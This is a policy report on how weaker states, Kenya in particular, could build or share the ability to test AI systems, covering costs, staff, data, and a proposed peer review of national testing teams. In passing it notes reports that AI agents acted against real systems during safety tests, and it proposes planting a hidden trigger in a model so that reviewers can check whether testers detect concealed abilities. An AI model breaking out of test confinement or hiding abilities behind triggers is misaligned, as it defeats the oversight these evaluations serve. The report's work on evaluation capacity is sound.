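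A state that doesn't take part in the tests has no say in which problems the testers look for. The Network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu and planned to meet at a summit in India in 2026, but no Indian institution had a recorded part in the tests. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. They can do this by hiring translators, but translators do not usually choose which kinds of fraud to test for.

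### Building skill or borrowing labour?

Defenders of joint testing can point to how quickly Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 its staff judged answers to questions that others had chosen. By July they were writing tasks, building tools for them and helping to analyse hacking tests. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya with four authors on each report, apparently the same four people. Both exercises let them work with engineers from some of the best-equipped institutes in the world, which few other jobs in Kenya could have offered.

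The government also gained visibility. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, an article by Mabonga from Kenya's state news agency, presented the country as the only African member of an alliance with the United States, Britain and Japan. At the founding meeting, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke as a member's representative and argued for AI safety that makes the benefits of innovation available to all nations.

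Both benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. A state news agency has reason to celebrate its government's diplomacy, and nobody has measured what the Kenyan staff learned. Nobody measured what officials learned from the African health reviews either, and some of that knowledge was lost through staff turnover. Skills gained in joint AI tests could be lost in the same way, especially in a team of four.

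Critics argue that the exercises use local knowledge without sharing control. Kenya supplied scarce language skills, ten new tasks and many hours of careful reading, while Singapore chose the platform, wrote the instructions and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the July tests or to keep using the tasks it had written. Two developers may also use the February results to improve their models in Kiswahili. Kenyan users would benefit too, but Kenya has no say in whether this happens.

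*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) makes a broader objection, that the AI safety institutes study the most advanced models while poorer countries mainly face risks from systems already in use, such as software that predicts which children need protection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of such systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They work for an organisation that conducts these audits and would like more funding for them. Still, the time Kenya's staff spent on the Network's questions left them less time for local systems.

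The critics are right about control in these exercises, but "borrowed labour" does not fully describe what Kenya did. Its staff worked for their own government, were listed as authors and overruled the automated judges. Their role was closer to a junior research partner's than to that of the anonymous workers who label data for AI companies. Junior partners normally take on more responsibility in later projects, and another exercise would show whether Kenya does.

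There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026, and AISI did not mention one in its account of the Network's meeting in Seoul that July. The members have concentrated on written guidance instead. Their July document covers existing automated tests but not how to build a new test or how to test agents, both of which Kenya's staff had done the year before. The members plan to write more guidance, with particular attention to agents, so Kenya's staff may still be able to use that experience.

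## What would a weaker state need to test AI by its own decision?

In the Network's joint exercises, Kenya's staff wrote tasks and judged answers, but other governments chose the models and ran them. A state that tests by its own decision chooses the model and the question, runs the test when it needs the answer, repeats it when the model changes, and publishes the result without asking permission.

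Suppose the health ministry of the invented country with ten provinces wants to put a chatbot in its clinics, and officials need to know whether it gives dangerous advice in the country's main language. Testers write 600 questions and ask the chatbot each one ten times. If each answer is about 500 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word), the 6,000 answers come to 3 million tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the answers would cost between about $1 and $225. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks.

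The computing would cost more in many languages than in English, because models split the same text into more tokens. Even at three times the price, it would probably be easier to arrange than five weeks of a nurse's time.

### Staff and budgets

Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. DSIT, the ministry that funds it, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The plan is meant to keep current operations going, but inflation will reduce what a fixed sum can buy.

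Most institutes are far smaller. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new institutes at $10 million and their staff at a few dozen people. The budget figure is best read as a rough typical size, because they count eleven institutes and, at $1.30 to the pound, Britain's alone would account for about $86 million of the implied $110 million total. Kenya's institute, with its four named authors, may be smaller still.

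A budget does not guarantee staff. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI website, notes that the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it wanted to hire. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, and add that large companies in rich countries offer better pay and equipment. If the British institute has to recruit in California, the invented country will struggle to keep a good engineer on civil service pay. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts who have left to help from abroad.

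### What a test costs to run

A government that sends paid queries to a company's model needs no powerful computers of its own. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, describes about 1,000 runs on each of seven agents, at an estimated total cost of $1,500. Multiplying the paper's token counts by its listed prices gives about $2,400, but either sum is small for a government.

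The other costs in this table come from Hugging Face.

| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Seven agents, 1,000 everyday tasks each (*Risky-Bench*) | $1,500 to $2,400 |
| One agent, a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,800 |
| One agent, reproducing 20 AI research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, once | $40,000 |
| The same, eight times over | $320,000 |

The jump in the last row comes from repeating tests, which testers often cannot avoid. On one set of agent tasks, the success rate was 60% on single runs but 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A government deciding whether to let an agent handle pension payments would care more about the 25% figure.

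Testers can save money by asking fewer questions. For plain question sets, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than testing their safety. A small sample may show which of two chatbots is better on average but miss the one answer in a thousand that recommends a fatal dose.

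The cost of testing also depends on the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports average costs from about $4 to $90 per long AI research task, and the most expensive model did only slightly better than one that cost $16.50. A government can't save money by testing the cheaper model if it wants to know what the most expensive one can do.

A government that wants to run a model itself can rent processors by the hour. *AIProver* (2026) gives Amazon's September 2026 list price as $6.88 an hour for an H100, a graphics processor commonly used for AI, while Hugging Face assumed $2.50 in April. Renting a machine with eight of them day and night for a year at Amazon's price would cost about $480,000, or 5% of a typical new institute's budget.

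An institute with $10 million can afford that, but a ministry with no testing budget may not be able to. Adan and colleagues note that providers set prices in dollars, so a test becomes more expensive when the local currency falls. Rented computers also need a stable connection, which the poorest states often lack. The United Nations therefore recommends that these states combine a small amount of local computing power with rented capacity.

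### Queries, internals and downloadable models

A tester who can only query a model sees just its inputs and outputs. That is enough for the clinic chatbot, because the ministry wants to know what patients will be told. But queries often can't establish whether a model hides an ability, or what it could do without its safeguards. The provider can also close the account or replace the model during a test.

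Deeper access depends mostly on the developer. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* quotes the UN's scientific panel on AI as saying that government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand more. A small state could pass the same law, but a foreign company might then leave its market, which would cost the company little.

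Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model answers. A government that has them can repeat a test on the same version years later. It can also study the model's internal calculations, train away its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and keep dangerous test questions off a company's servers.

In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new releases on his weblog, mentioned downloadable models with between 27 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. One with 304 billion takes up 167 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that model needs at least three, and a little more in practice. Stored as compactly, the largest would need at least twelve, which means two of the eight-processor machines, at about $880 for an eight-hour day at Amazon's price. The smallest fits on a single processor.

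Downloadable weights do not help a government examine a model that its developer keeps private. If the clinic chatbot runs on a closed model, tests of a downloadable one do not show how the chatbot behaves. Even when the underlying model is public, testing its weights does not cover the filters, instructions and software that a company adds to its product. The tests also come too late to affect the release. If testers find that a published model helps people make a poison, nobody can recall the copies.

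### Test data and the right to publish

Several African projects have built test data that other governments could reuse. IrokoBench contains three human-translated tests in 17 African languages. AfroBench combines 22 datasets covering 64 languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English, so a low score could come from a weak model or a poor adaptation.

Translating a test does not fix it if its questions are the wrong ones. Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan organisation, criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. The invented country's testers would need questions about malaria, and about what a nurse should do when the nearest laboratory is a day away. Adan and colleagues don't report what such data costs to make. Some projects avoided the question of cost by relying on volunteers, which limits how much data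 they can produce.

Testers also need legal protection. Researchers who probe a model for weaknesses risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Some have called for a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to punish good-faith testing. A government could protect testers under its own law at little cost, though this would not stop a foreign company from closing their accounts.

The right to examine a system and publish the findings matters at least as much when the government itself uses the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give three examples.

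- Amnesty International tried to audit software that matches people's records for the Indian state of Telangana. It could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.
- In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine the city's facial recognition system. They found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives to which the law restricted it.
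- Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation audited a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risks. It delivered the report in March 2020, and nobody has released it.

Only Buenos Aires had an institution with the power to force the system open to inspection. A testing body that depends on the ministry it examines could, like the welfare auditors, finish a report and be unable to publish it.

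### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for African AI evaluations between November 2022 and December 2025. In more than 200 sources, they found twelve projects with enough public documentation to analyse. They asked who had design authority (power over the test) and who had infrastructure authority (power over the means of running it).

| Where the means came from | Projects | African teams' position |
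|---|---|---|
| Company credits, sometimes with grants | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, InkubaLM | Designed and published their work, but relied on credits that run out or that a company can withdraw |
| A foundation grant or their own universities | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | Controlled design, testing and publication |
| The lead institutes of joint exercises | Kenya's work in two exercises | Contributed tasks, translations and judgements |
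| Universities and a company abroad | A medical knowledge test and a study of fetal ultrasound | Supplied images, or had no recorded part |
| No models run | Qhala's critique and a Rwandan review | Controlled only their own analysis |

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a computer needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which would cost $50 to $140 at the two prices above. The team also prepared 270 hours of training recordings and 6,910 test samples, which almost certainly took far more effort. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the processors. SAfriSenti, a South African university project, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test how well models recognise opinions. It had no dedicated funding and used university computers and some paid cloud services.

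The ultrasound study also suggests that hardware is often not the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries collected images from 120 patients, and a team in Barcelona did all the analysis on a single standard graphics card. Ten African co-authors received credit for collecting the images. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional support and authority to run the study themselves.

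These cases only partly show whether a weaker state could test what it likes. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models that the teams trained or adapted themselves, so they needed no company's permission. Neither shows that a small team could examine a closed model against its developer's wishes. "Controlled" is also a generous word for Sunbird. Adan and her co-authors count a charity's grant as the team's own because the funder cannot take it back at will, but grants still end.

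All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources. None documented a standing team with dedicated computing power and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute comes closest, since it has the team and the mandate. A model can change several times a year, so a project that ends after one study cannot show whether the clinic chatbot is still safe after the next update.

### Who offers help, and for how long

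Company credits are the easiest support for a small team to use. OpenAI and Anthropic tie their credits to a project and require a new application afterwards. Amazon's credits last 12 months, and Google's expire at the end of each cycle. None of the programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. If a company pays for the queries a team uses to test it, the team may hesitate to report the worst findings, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

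Donors offer much more computing power, mainly for building technology. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million hours of processor time for 130 African innovators, an average of about 11,500 hours each. That is enough for more than 500 studies the size of Sunbird's. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development and the Italian computing centre Cineca provide the time as part of Italy's Mattei Plan for Africa. But the offer is for start-ups and other private firms working on climate, food and voice technology, so a government testing team may not qualify.

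In October 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP also began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026).

The UN's largest proposal is a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, for which Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. In an earlier speech published by the United Nations, he suggested computing credits, fellowships and shared regional centres. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so the sum depends on what governments, companies and charities choose to give. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* also lists 14 countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, India and China, that have nominated institutions to a network for building AI capacity.

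Testing is a small part of these plans, although that may be changing. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, stressed the need to move from access to AI towards the ability to shape and govern it. In November the UN's scientific panel said that the capacity to evaluate AI helps determine whether a country benefits from it, according to UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

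Help from other testing institutes is closer to what a small team needs. The 2024 article on the OECD's site mentions staff exchanges between Britain and the United States and shared computing between Britain and Canada, and suggests that institutes could lend experts to developing countries. An engineer who spends a year with the invented country's team would probably help more than the same money spent on credits, as long as somebody local stays on afterwards.

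Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the gap is mainly in funding, and that skills follow once somebody pays for evaluations. They point to Brazil, whose national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% of that, or under $21 million, going to oversight and governance. They want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the AI they finance. This would suit systems such as the clinic chatbot. If a bank financed a $20 million project and reserved 1% for testing, the testers would have $200,000. That funding would still be tied to a single project, though, unless a permanent body did the testing for one project after another.

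### Does every state need its own testers?

Many states could reasonably decide not to build an institute. In health, a small country does not need a laboratory for every rare virus, because it can send samples to a reference laboratory abroad, as WHO's yearly form allows. Applying this idea to AI is an inference, but there is a good case for it. If ten states each paid $1 million a year, they could together run one institute of the typical size. Separately, each could afford only a handful of staff and would compete with the others for the same engineers.

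Pooling would also avoid waste. Hugging Face says that developers, universities and auditors all pay to run the same tests on the same models because they publish a single score rather than the detailed records that others could build on. A model also behaves much the same wherever it runs, so if testers in London find that it can break into a bank's network, the finding holds in the invented country too.

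The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, along with regional hubs, shared computing power, datasets in many languages and a voluntary trust fund. The article on the OECD's site suggests that institutes could divide the work by region or subject.

AI safety institutes differ from reference laboratories in who chooses the question. A health ministry sends a laboratory its own sample and receives an answer about its own patient, whereas the institutes mostly publish results on models and dangers they have chosen themselves. The invented country could rely on those results for only some of its questions.

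| Question | Can the state rely on another institute's result? |
|---|---|
| Can this model help criminals break into networks? | Usually, if the institute tested the same version and tried hard to draw out its abilities |
| Does it refuse harmful requests in the local language? | Only if fluent speakers judged the answers |
| Does the clinic chatbot give safe advice? | No, because the result depends on local software, diseases and patients |
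| Is it still safe after an update? | Only if the institute keeps testing it |

A regional laboratory would help with the second and fourth questions if its members could decide what it tests. Otherwise, a small member might be in Kenya's position, supplying translations for tests that a larger neighbour runs. The conditions that Adan and colleagues propose for joint tests would also suit a shared laboratory. Each participant would lead at least one part, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. Each participant could also publish separately and keep using the data it helped to make, on written terms that last several years.

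An institute could not share some of its results. Tests of weapons-related abilities may involve state secrets, and a developer may give an institute access to its model only if the details stay confidential. A state without its own access would then receive a conclusion with little of the evidence for it. It would also have to consider whether the institute's government wants to protect the developer.

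### What a relying state must still be able to judge

Relying on foreign test results takes some skill. Before the invented country accepts one, somebody in its government has to check that the institute tested the version on sale, not an earlier one. They need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and who judged the answers. They also need to notice when a test of English-speaking users is used to claim that the model is safe in general.

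A weaker state can also repeat part of a foreign institute's test. One hundred runs would cost about $20 to $35 at the rates reported for *Risky-Bench*, and about $400 to $9,000 for long research tasks. If the institute reports a 30% success rate but 100 repeat runs produce 50 successes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the state has good reason to ask for the institute's records.

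A repeat of this size would miss a small error. It is also possible only if the institute shares its questions and the state has access to the same model. If the institute keeps its questions secret, the state's best option may be to send one of its own testers to work there, so it would need at least one tester.

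## How could AI evaluation capacity be assessed by peers, and where does the health comparison fail?

A government that relies on another government's AI tests needs to know how good the testers are, but there is no agreed way to find out. One method, inferred from the health reviews, would have a state score its own AI evaluation capacity and testers from other governments visit and score it separately. The state's team could also repeat a test whose result the visitors already know. Nobody seems to have published a design like this. Existing proposals mostly concern how well states regulate AI, and some would restrict trade with states that fail.

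Pandemic preparedness reviews are a good model for how peers could assess AI evaluation capacity, but a poor guide to why powerful states would agree to be assessed.

### Five capacities

Suppose the invented country with ten provinces has set up a small team to test the chatbot in its clinics. A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) has 56 indicators, which is too many for a team of this size, so the assessment could cover five capacities.

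| Capacity | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One official whose job includes testing AI | At least three, with engineering skills and knowledge of the subjects they test | The same people in permanent posts |
| Computing power and models | Can send questions to commercial models | Has the computing power to run a downloadable model | Can also run several models at once |
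| Test material | Uses public tests | Has its own unpublished questions in the main local language | Renews the questions every year |
| Running a test | Has completed a test in the past two years | Checks its records for faults and keeps them well enough for others to repeat the test | Has repeated another institute's test and explained any difference |
| Independence | Has a written mandate to test systems the government uses | Publishes results without a minister's approval | Can make the government's suppliers open their systems to testers |

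Level 1 means that nothing is in place. Level 4 also requires funding for at least three years, and level 5 requires that the state has helped another state build the same capacity. Both conditions are adapted from the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). As in State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR), a state must meet each level before it claims the next, and each level is worth 20 points.

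The officials would score themselves first and send the visitors their evidence. Unlike in a JEE, the visitors would write down their own scores before seeing the officials' scores. The two sides would then discuss the differences, because officials often know of evidence that visitors have missed.

Five testers from at least four governments would make the visit. Any government that sent a tester would have to host an assessment within two years, because few rich states have hosted the health evaluations their experts help carry out.

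There are probably enough testers for peer assessments. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Thirty assessments a year, each taking five people two weeks including preparation, would need 300 working weeks, or about seven full-time posts. But most of these evaluators work for a handful of organisations, so the same few governments would do most of the reviewing until others had trained reviewers.

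The reviewers would also need rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should control what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also proposes that companies should encourage them to share where they disagree with one another and with company staff. The organisers of a peer assessment could meet that last condition by publishing both sets of scores with the reasons for each. The host could comment but, unlike in a JEE, could not delay publication.

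Support would depend on the findings rather than the total score, so officials would have less reason to mark themselves down. The two sides would agree on at most one action for each capacity, with a cost and, if possible, a partner willing to help.

### Repeating a known test

For the practical task, an experienced institute gives a downloadable model a set of hacking puzzles and records a success rate of 40% over 1,000 attempts. A month before the visit, it sends the host's team the puzzles, the model and the settings, but not the result. The team makes 100 attempts and reports its own success rate and any problems. If the team runs the test properly, chance will rarely move its result more than about 10 points from 40%. The attempts might cost anywhere from $20 to $9,000, depending on the puzzles.

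The team must also keep the model inside an isolated network, which experienced testers sometimes fail to do. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026, when AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real systems during its tests, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts.

Suppose the team reports 22% and concludes that the model is weaker than people think. The visitors read the logs and find that a tool crashed in 31 of the 100 attempts, and that the team counted those attempts as failures. Without them, the model succeeded in 22 of 69 attempts, or 32%, which is close enough to 40% that the difference could be due to chance.

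A team should not fail only because its first result was wrong. In the Network's first joint exercise, Singapore's institute reported a wrong mathematics score and corrected it after comparing records with two other institutes. So the visitors should mostly judge whether a team looks for the cause of a surprising result. The team in the example had the logs but did not read them, so it stays at level 2 for running a test.

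### Two gaps of the same size

The invented country's scores might look like this.

| Capacity | Self-score | External score | Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 60 | 0 | Both sides saw the same contracts |
| Computing power and models | 80 | 40 | 40 | Unclear indicator |
| Test material | 60 | 80 | −20 | Officials missed some evidence |
| Running a test | 80 | 40 | 40 | Overstatement |
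| Independence | 80 | 60 | 20 | Generous reading |

On average, the country gave itself 72 points and the visitors gave it 56, a gap of 16. The two 40-point gaps have different causes, which readers can't tell from the scores alone.

The officials and the visitors agree on the facts about computing power. The country owns no suitable computers but has a paid three-year contract with a regional centre. Only the officials counted the contract, and the indicator does not specify whether contracts should count. A rule like WHO's for laboratory tests done abroad would count computing power that a state can use for any test it chooses, whoever owns the machines. Under that rule both sides would choose level 4, and the average gap would fall from 16 points to 8.

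On the indicator for running a test, the two sides disagree about the facts. The officials claimed level 4 because the team had repeated a foreign institute's test the year before. The visitors learn that a consultant did the work and then left, and that nobody can find the records. Rewording the indicator would not resolve this disagreement. The score is too high, but the official who filled in the form may not have lied, because he or she may have relied on the consultant's final report.

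Results from other states would help confirm the diagnosis. If eight of ten states had a wide gap on computing power, the wording would be the likely cause. If only two had a wide gap on running a test, the visitors would have more reason to look at those two states.

The other two differences are more ordinary. A university under the education ministry maintains a set of medical questions in the main local language, but nobody on the testing team had thought to ask about it. On independence, the officials counted a new law that lets the team inspect suppliers' systems. The visitors asked whether the team could inspect the clinic chatbot, and the law doesn't allow this because it covers only future contracts and the chatbot's contract is older.

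The country could act on these findings at modest cost. A partner institute could lend an engineer for three months to teach the team to check its logs, and the health ministry could add a right of inspection when it renews the chatbot contract.

### Proposals to certify or review states

The best-developed proposal would attach much heavier consequences to a review. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, by checking whether they had adopted agreed rules on AI and could enforce them. For example, a state might have to require licences for large data centres and for training models above a threshold such as 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

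Certified states would refuse to import AI-dependent goods from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. A state might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish another state for breaking an agreement, because each hopes that others will do it. Here the restrictions would apply unless governments agreed to lift them.

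Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could begin and let the trade rules draw in the rest. Weaker states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would spare them the cost of building and updating a technical agency.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a forum under the G20 whose members would review one another's AI regulators. The forum would have no treaty. A member that fell short would face political pressure, and businesses might withdraw or invest less. Companies with very large models would also vote, although states together would hold twice as many votes. A state's share would depend on how many of these companies it hosted. Only G20 members and other states that hosted such a company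 would vote on the standards. The invented country might therefore have no vote, even though SCSP wants the forum to influence non-members as well.

A milder approach would be to publish ratings and rely on reputation. The World Internet Conference comes close to this by sorting 24 countries into tiers. It recommends that governments first exchange methods and test models together, and only later explore accepting one another's results. It also cites WHO's multinational Polaris II exercise of April 2026 as a lesson for rehearsing responses to AI emergencies, but it does not extend the health comparison to the JEE or to states' ability to test AI.

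| Scheme | Subject | Assessor | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer assessment inferred from health | A government's ability to test AI | Testers from other governments | Published scores and help |
| Trager and colleagues | A state's AI rules and enforcement | A new international organisation | Access to trade |
| SCSP | National AI regulators | Other members of a forum | Political pressure and lost investment |
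| World Internet Conference | Preparedness for AI risks | Researchers using public documents | Reputation |

A government could do well under any of the last three schemes without being able to run the break-in test. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which drew on specialists in aviation, nuclear power and finance, concluded that which institution to copy matters less than which tasks AI governance requires. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, but the point is sensible. Checking governments' testers is one of those tasks.

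### Aviation and financial crime

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft. The audits cover rules and practical matters, such as licensing and how a state resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance. ICAO does not enforce its standards, but other governments do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether countries meet them and can bar the airlines of a country that does not. The European Union and China have related policies.

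The FAA judges a country's oversight, not its individual airlines, so a well-run airline can lose its American routes because its government employs too few inspectors. According to Trager and colleagues, countries may also look to another government's decision when they make their own. One such decision came in 2015, when the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Egypt's Sharm el-Sheikh airport after a plane that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

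Aviation audits can also lead to help for the audited state. After ICAO found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined its staff to train people there, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. The concern was resolved. This is a single success reported by ICAO itself, so it doesn't show how often states get such help, but the help did address a specific weakness that the audit had found. In health, many priority actions never get donor support.

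The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In its mutual evaluations, evaluators check whether a country has the required rules and, separately, judge whether they work against 11 outcomes. FATF can put countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. SCSP cites the effect of grey-listing on foreign investment in Pakistan as an example of the consequences.

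Neither SCSP nor Trager and colleagues estimate how much such measures have cost weaker states. Some of the costs probably fall on people with no influence over the result, such as an exporter whose bank becomes more cautious. The harm is also likely to be greater in countries with few other investors or trade routes.

Consequences can still make an agreement work better. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found international treaties were much more likely to have their intended effects if they had a trade component. The Independent Panel also presents aviation as a model for pandemic monitoring because the industry looks for risks before flights and investigates every incident. But officials who might lose trade over a low score have good reason to hide their logs, and the visitors in the example learned the most from those logs.

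Trade penalties for a poor assessment would also be out of proportion to the harm. Unsafe planes endanger the other countries they fly to, but bad AI testers mainly endanger their own country unless others rely on their results. The natural consequence is that other governments stop relying on the team's results until it improves.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, already has a similar arrangement. The bodies that test the goods review one another, and participating countries may not demand duplicate tests. AI institutes should not copy this ban, because Singapore found its error by repeating a test. They could accept one another's results and repeat a small sample of the tests.

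### Paperwork and speed

A country can earn a score for paperwork. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, for example, it can earn a tier for testing by publishing a guide. The practical task is the best protection against this, and it is easier to arrange in AI than in health. An institute can send a model and some puzzles to any government for a small sum, but nobody can start a real outbreak to test a health ministry.

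Governments could still prepare for the review, for example by hiring a consultant for the month. To guard against this, reviewers could ask any member of the team to rerun part of the test during the visit. Repeating a known test doesn't show whether a team can discover something new, so the organisers could also alter a downloadable model to solve certain puzzles only after an unusual instruction, then ask the team to find out what the model could do. Governments could still prepare for the review of staff and independence, where reviewers would rely mostly on documents.

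The pace of change in AI is a harder problem. A JEE every four to five years suits laboratories and laws, but AI models can change several times a year, and skills can become outdated almost as quickly. Assessors could therefore visit every two or three years and set a practical task online every six months. Ten members of the International Network would together complete 20 tasks a year, about the number of JEEs that WHO ran in 2025.

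*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, reports that critics of proposed AI regulators doubt an international body could update its standards fast enough. The practical task partly avoids this problem. It measures how closely a team matches a reference result and how well it explains any difference, so the organisers could change the puzzles every time and keep the same scale. They would still have to add new kinds of test when AI systems gained new abilities, because a team that did well on question sets might be unable to test agents.

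### No duty to have testers

By the time of the first Joint External Evaluation (JEE), the International Health Regulations (IHR) had required states to have core capacities for years. No such requirement exists for AI evaluation, so a low score would not show that a state had broken a commitment. The state might reasonably have chosen to rely on a shared institute instead of building its own capacity.

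Binding domestic law on AI is also rare, accounting for only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected from twenty jurisdictions. The negotiation of the Council of Europe's convention also shows who might write a minimum standard. Eleven states from outside the Council took part. Five were Latin American, the other six were high-income, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana did not join the convention's committee as observers until 2025, after the text was final.

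A voluntary pilot would not need a treaty. Six countries tried the forerunner of the JEE in 2015, and the JEE is still voluntary. The International Network could write the level descriptions, since its first guidance document already covers how to run a good test. It also shares practical tools, and AISI presented its new Engineering Playbook at the members' meeting in July 2026. Technical work may be easier to agree on than principles. *International AI Institutions* cites research finding that experts from the United States and China readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

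Volunteer states could therefore run a pilot without a duty to take part, but a system like SPAR, in which nearly every state reports every year because it has to, would not be possible. States with the least capacity would be the least likely to volunteer, unless they expected help.

### Models that belong to companies

If access to unreleased models counted towards the score, a state could lose points because a foreign company refused to grant it. The scale above avoids this by requiring access only to commercial and downloadable models. The report could separately list which developers have given the government deeper access and on what terms.

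Some developers may become more open to outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum cites statements by the heads of several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in favour of letting outside organisations work inside their firms. These executives have not promised access to every government, and deeper access would not show that testers had used it well. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this last point in its title.

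Perhaps reviewers should assess testing organisations instead of states, since non-profits do much of the outside testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or vendors they choose. That argument overlooks government institutes, but the proposed body could assess them in the same way as private evaluators. Its assessments would not cover whether a government has the legal power to test and the staff to understand the results, which matter most to a state that relies on others.

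The objection about ownership still holds, because a peer assessment can show that a government's testers are good enough to examine a closed model, but it can't make the company give them access.

### Secret tests

Some AI tests, especially those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, lose their value or become dangerous when outsiders see them. A reviewer who cannot see the questions will struggle to judge whether they are any good. JEE teams also deal with sensitive subjects, but a health ministry can describe how it transports dangerous samples without giving the team access to them.

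The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has faced a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services. To protect that information, it limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. States could also brief the agency's head in private. Trager and colleagues think that such measures would help with AI but not fully solve the problem, since states with the most advanced AI companies would probably still withhold some knowledge.

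Reviewers could assess AI evaluation capacity through the practical task, which uses material that all sides may see, and infer that a team that handles ordinary puzzles well probably handles secret ones competently too. That inference is weakest for the most important tests. Assessments would also be less equal, because a state that runs many secret tests could show only a small part of its work, while a state that runs none could show everything.

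### The strongest states

Rich states would have even less reason to host a review of their AI testers than to host a JEE, because a low score could embarrass an institute that other governments rely on. They might also suspect the reviewers' motives. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments could use international monitoring to learn about rivals' leading companies. The United States has left WHO and voted against the UN's pandemic declaration, so it seems very unlikely to welcome foreign assessors to CAISI.

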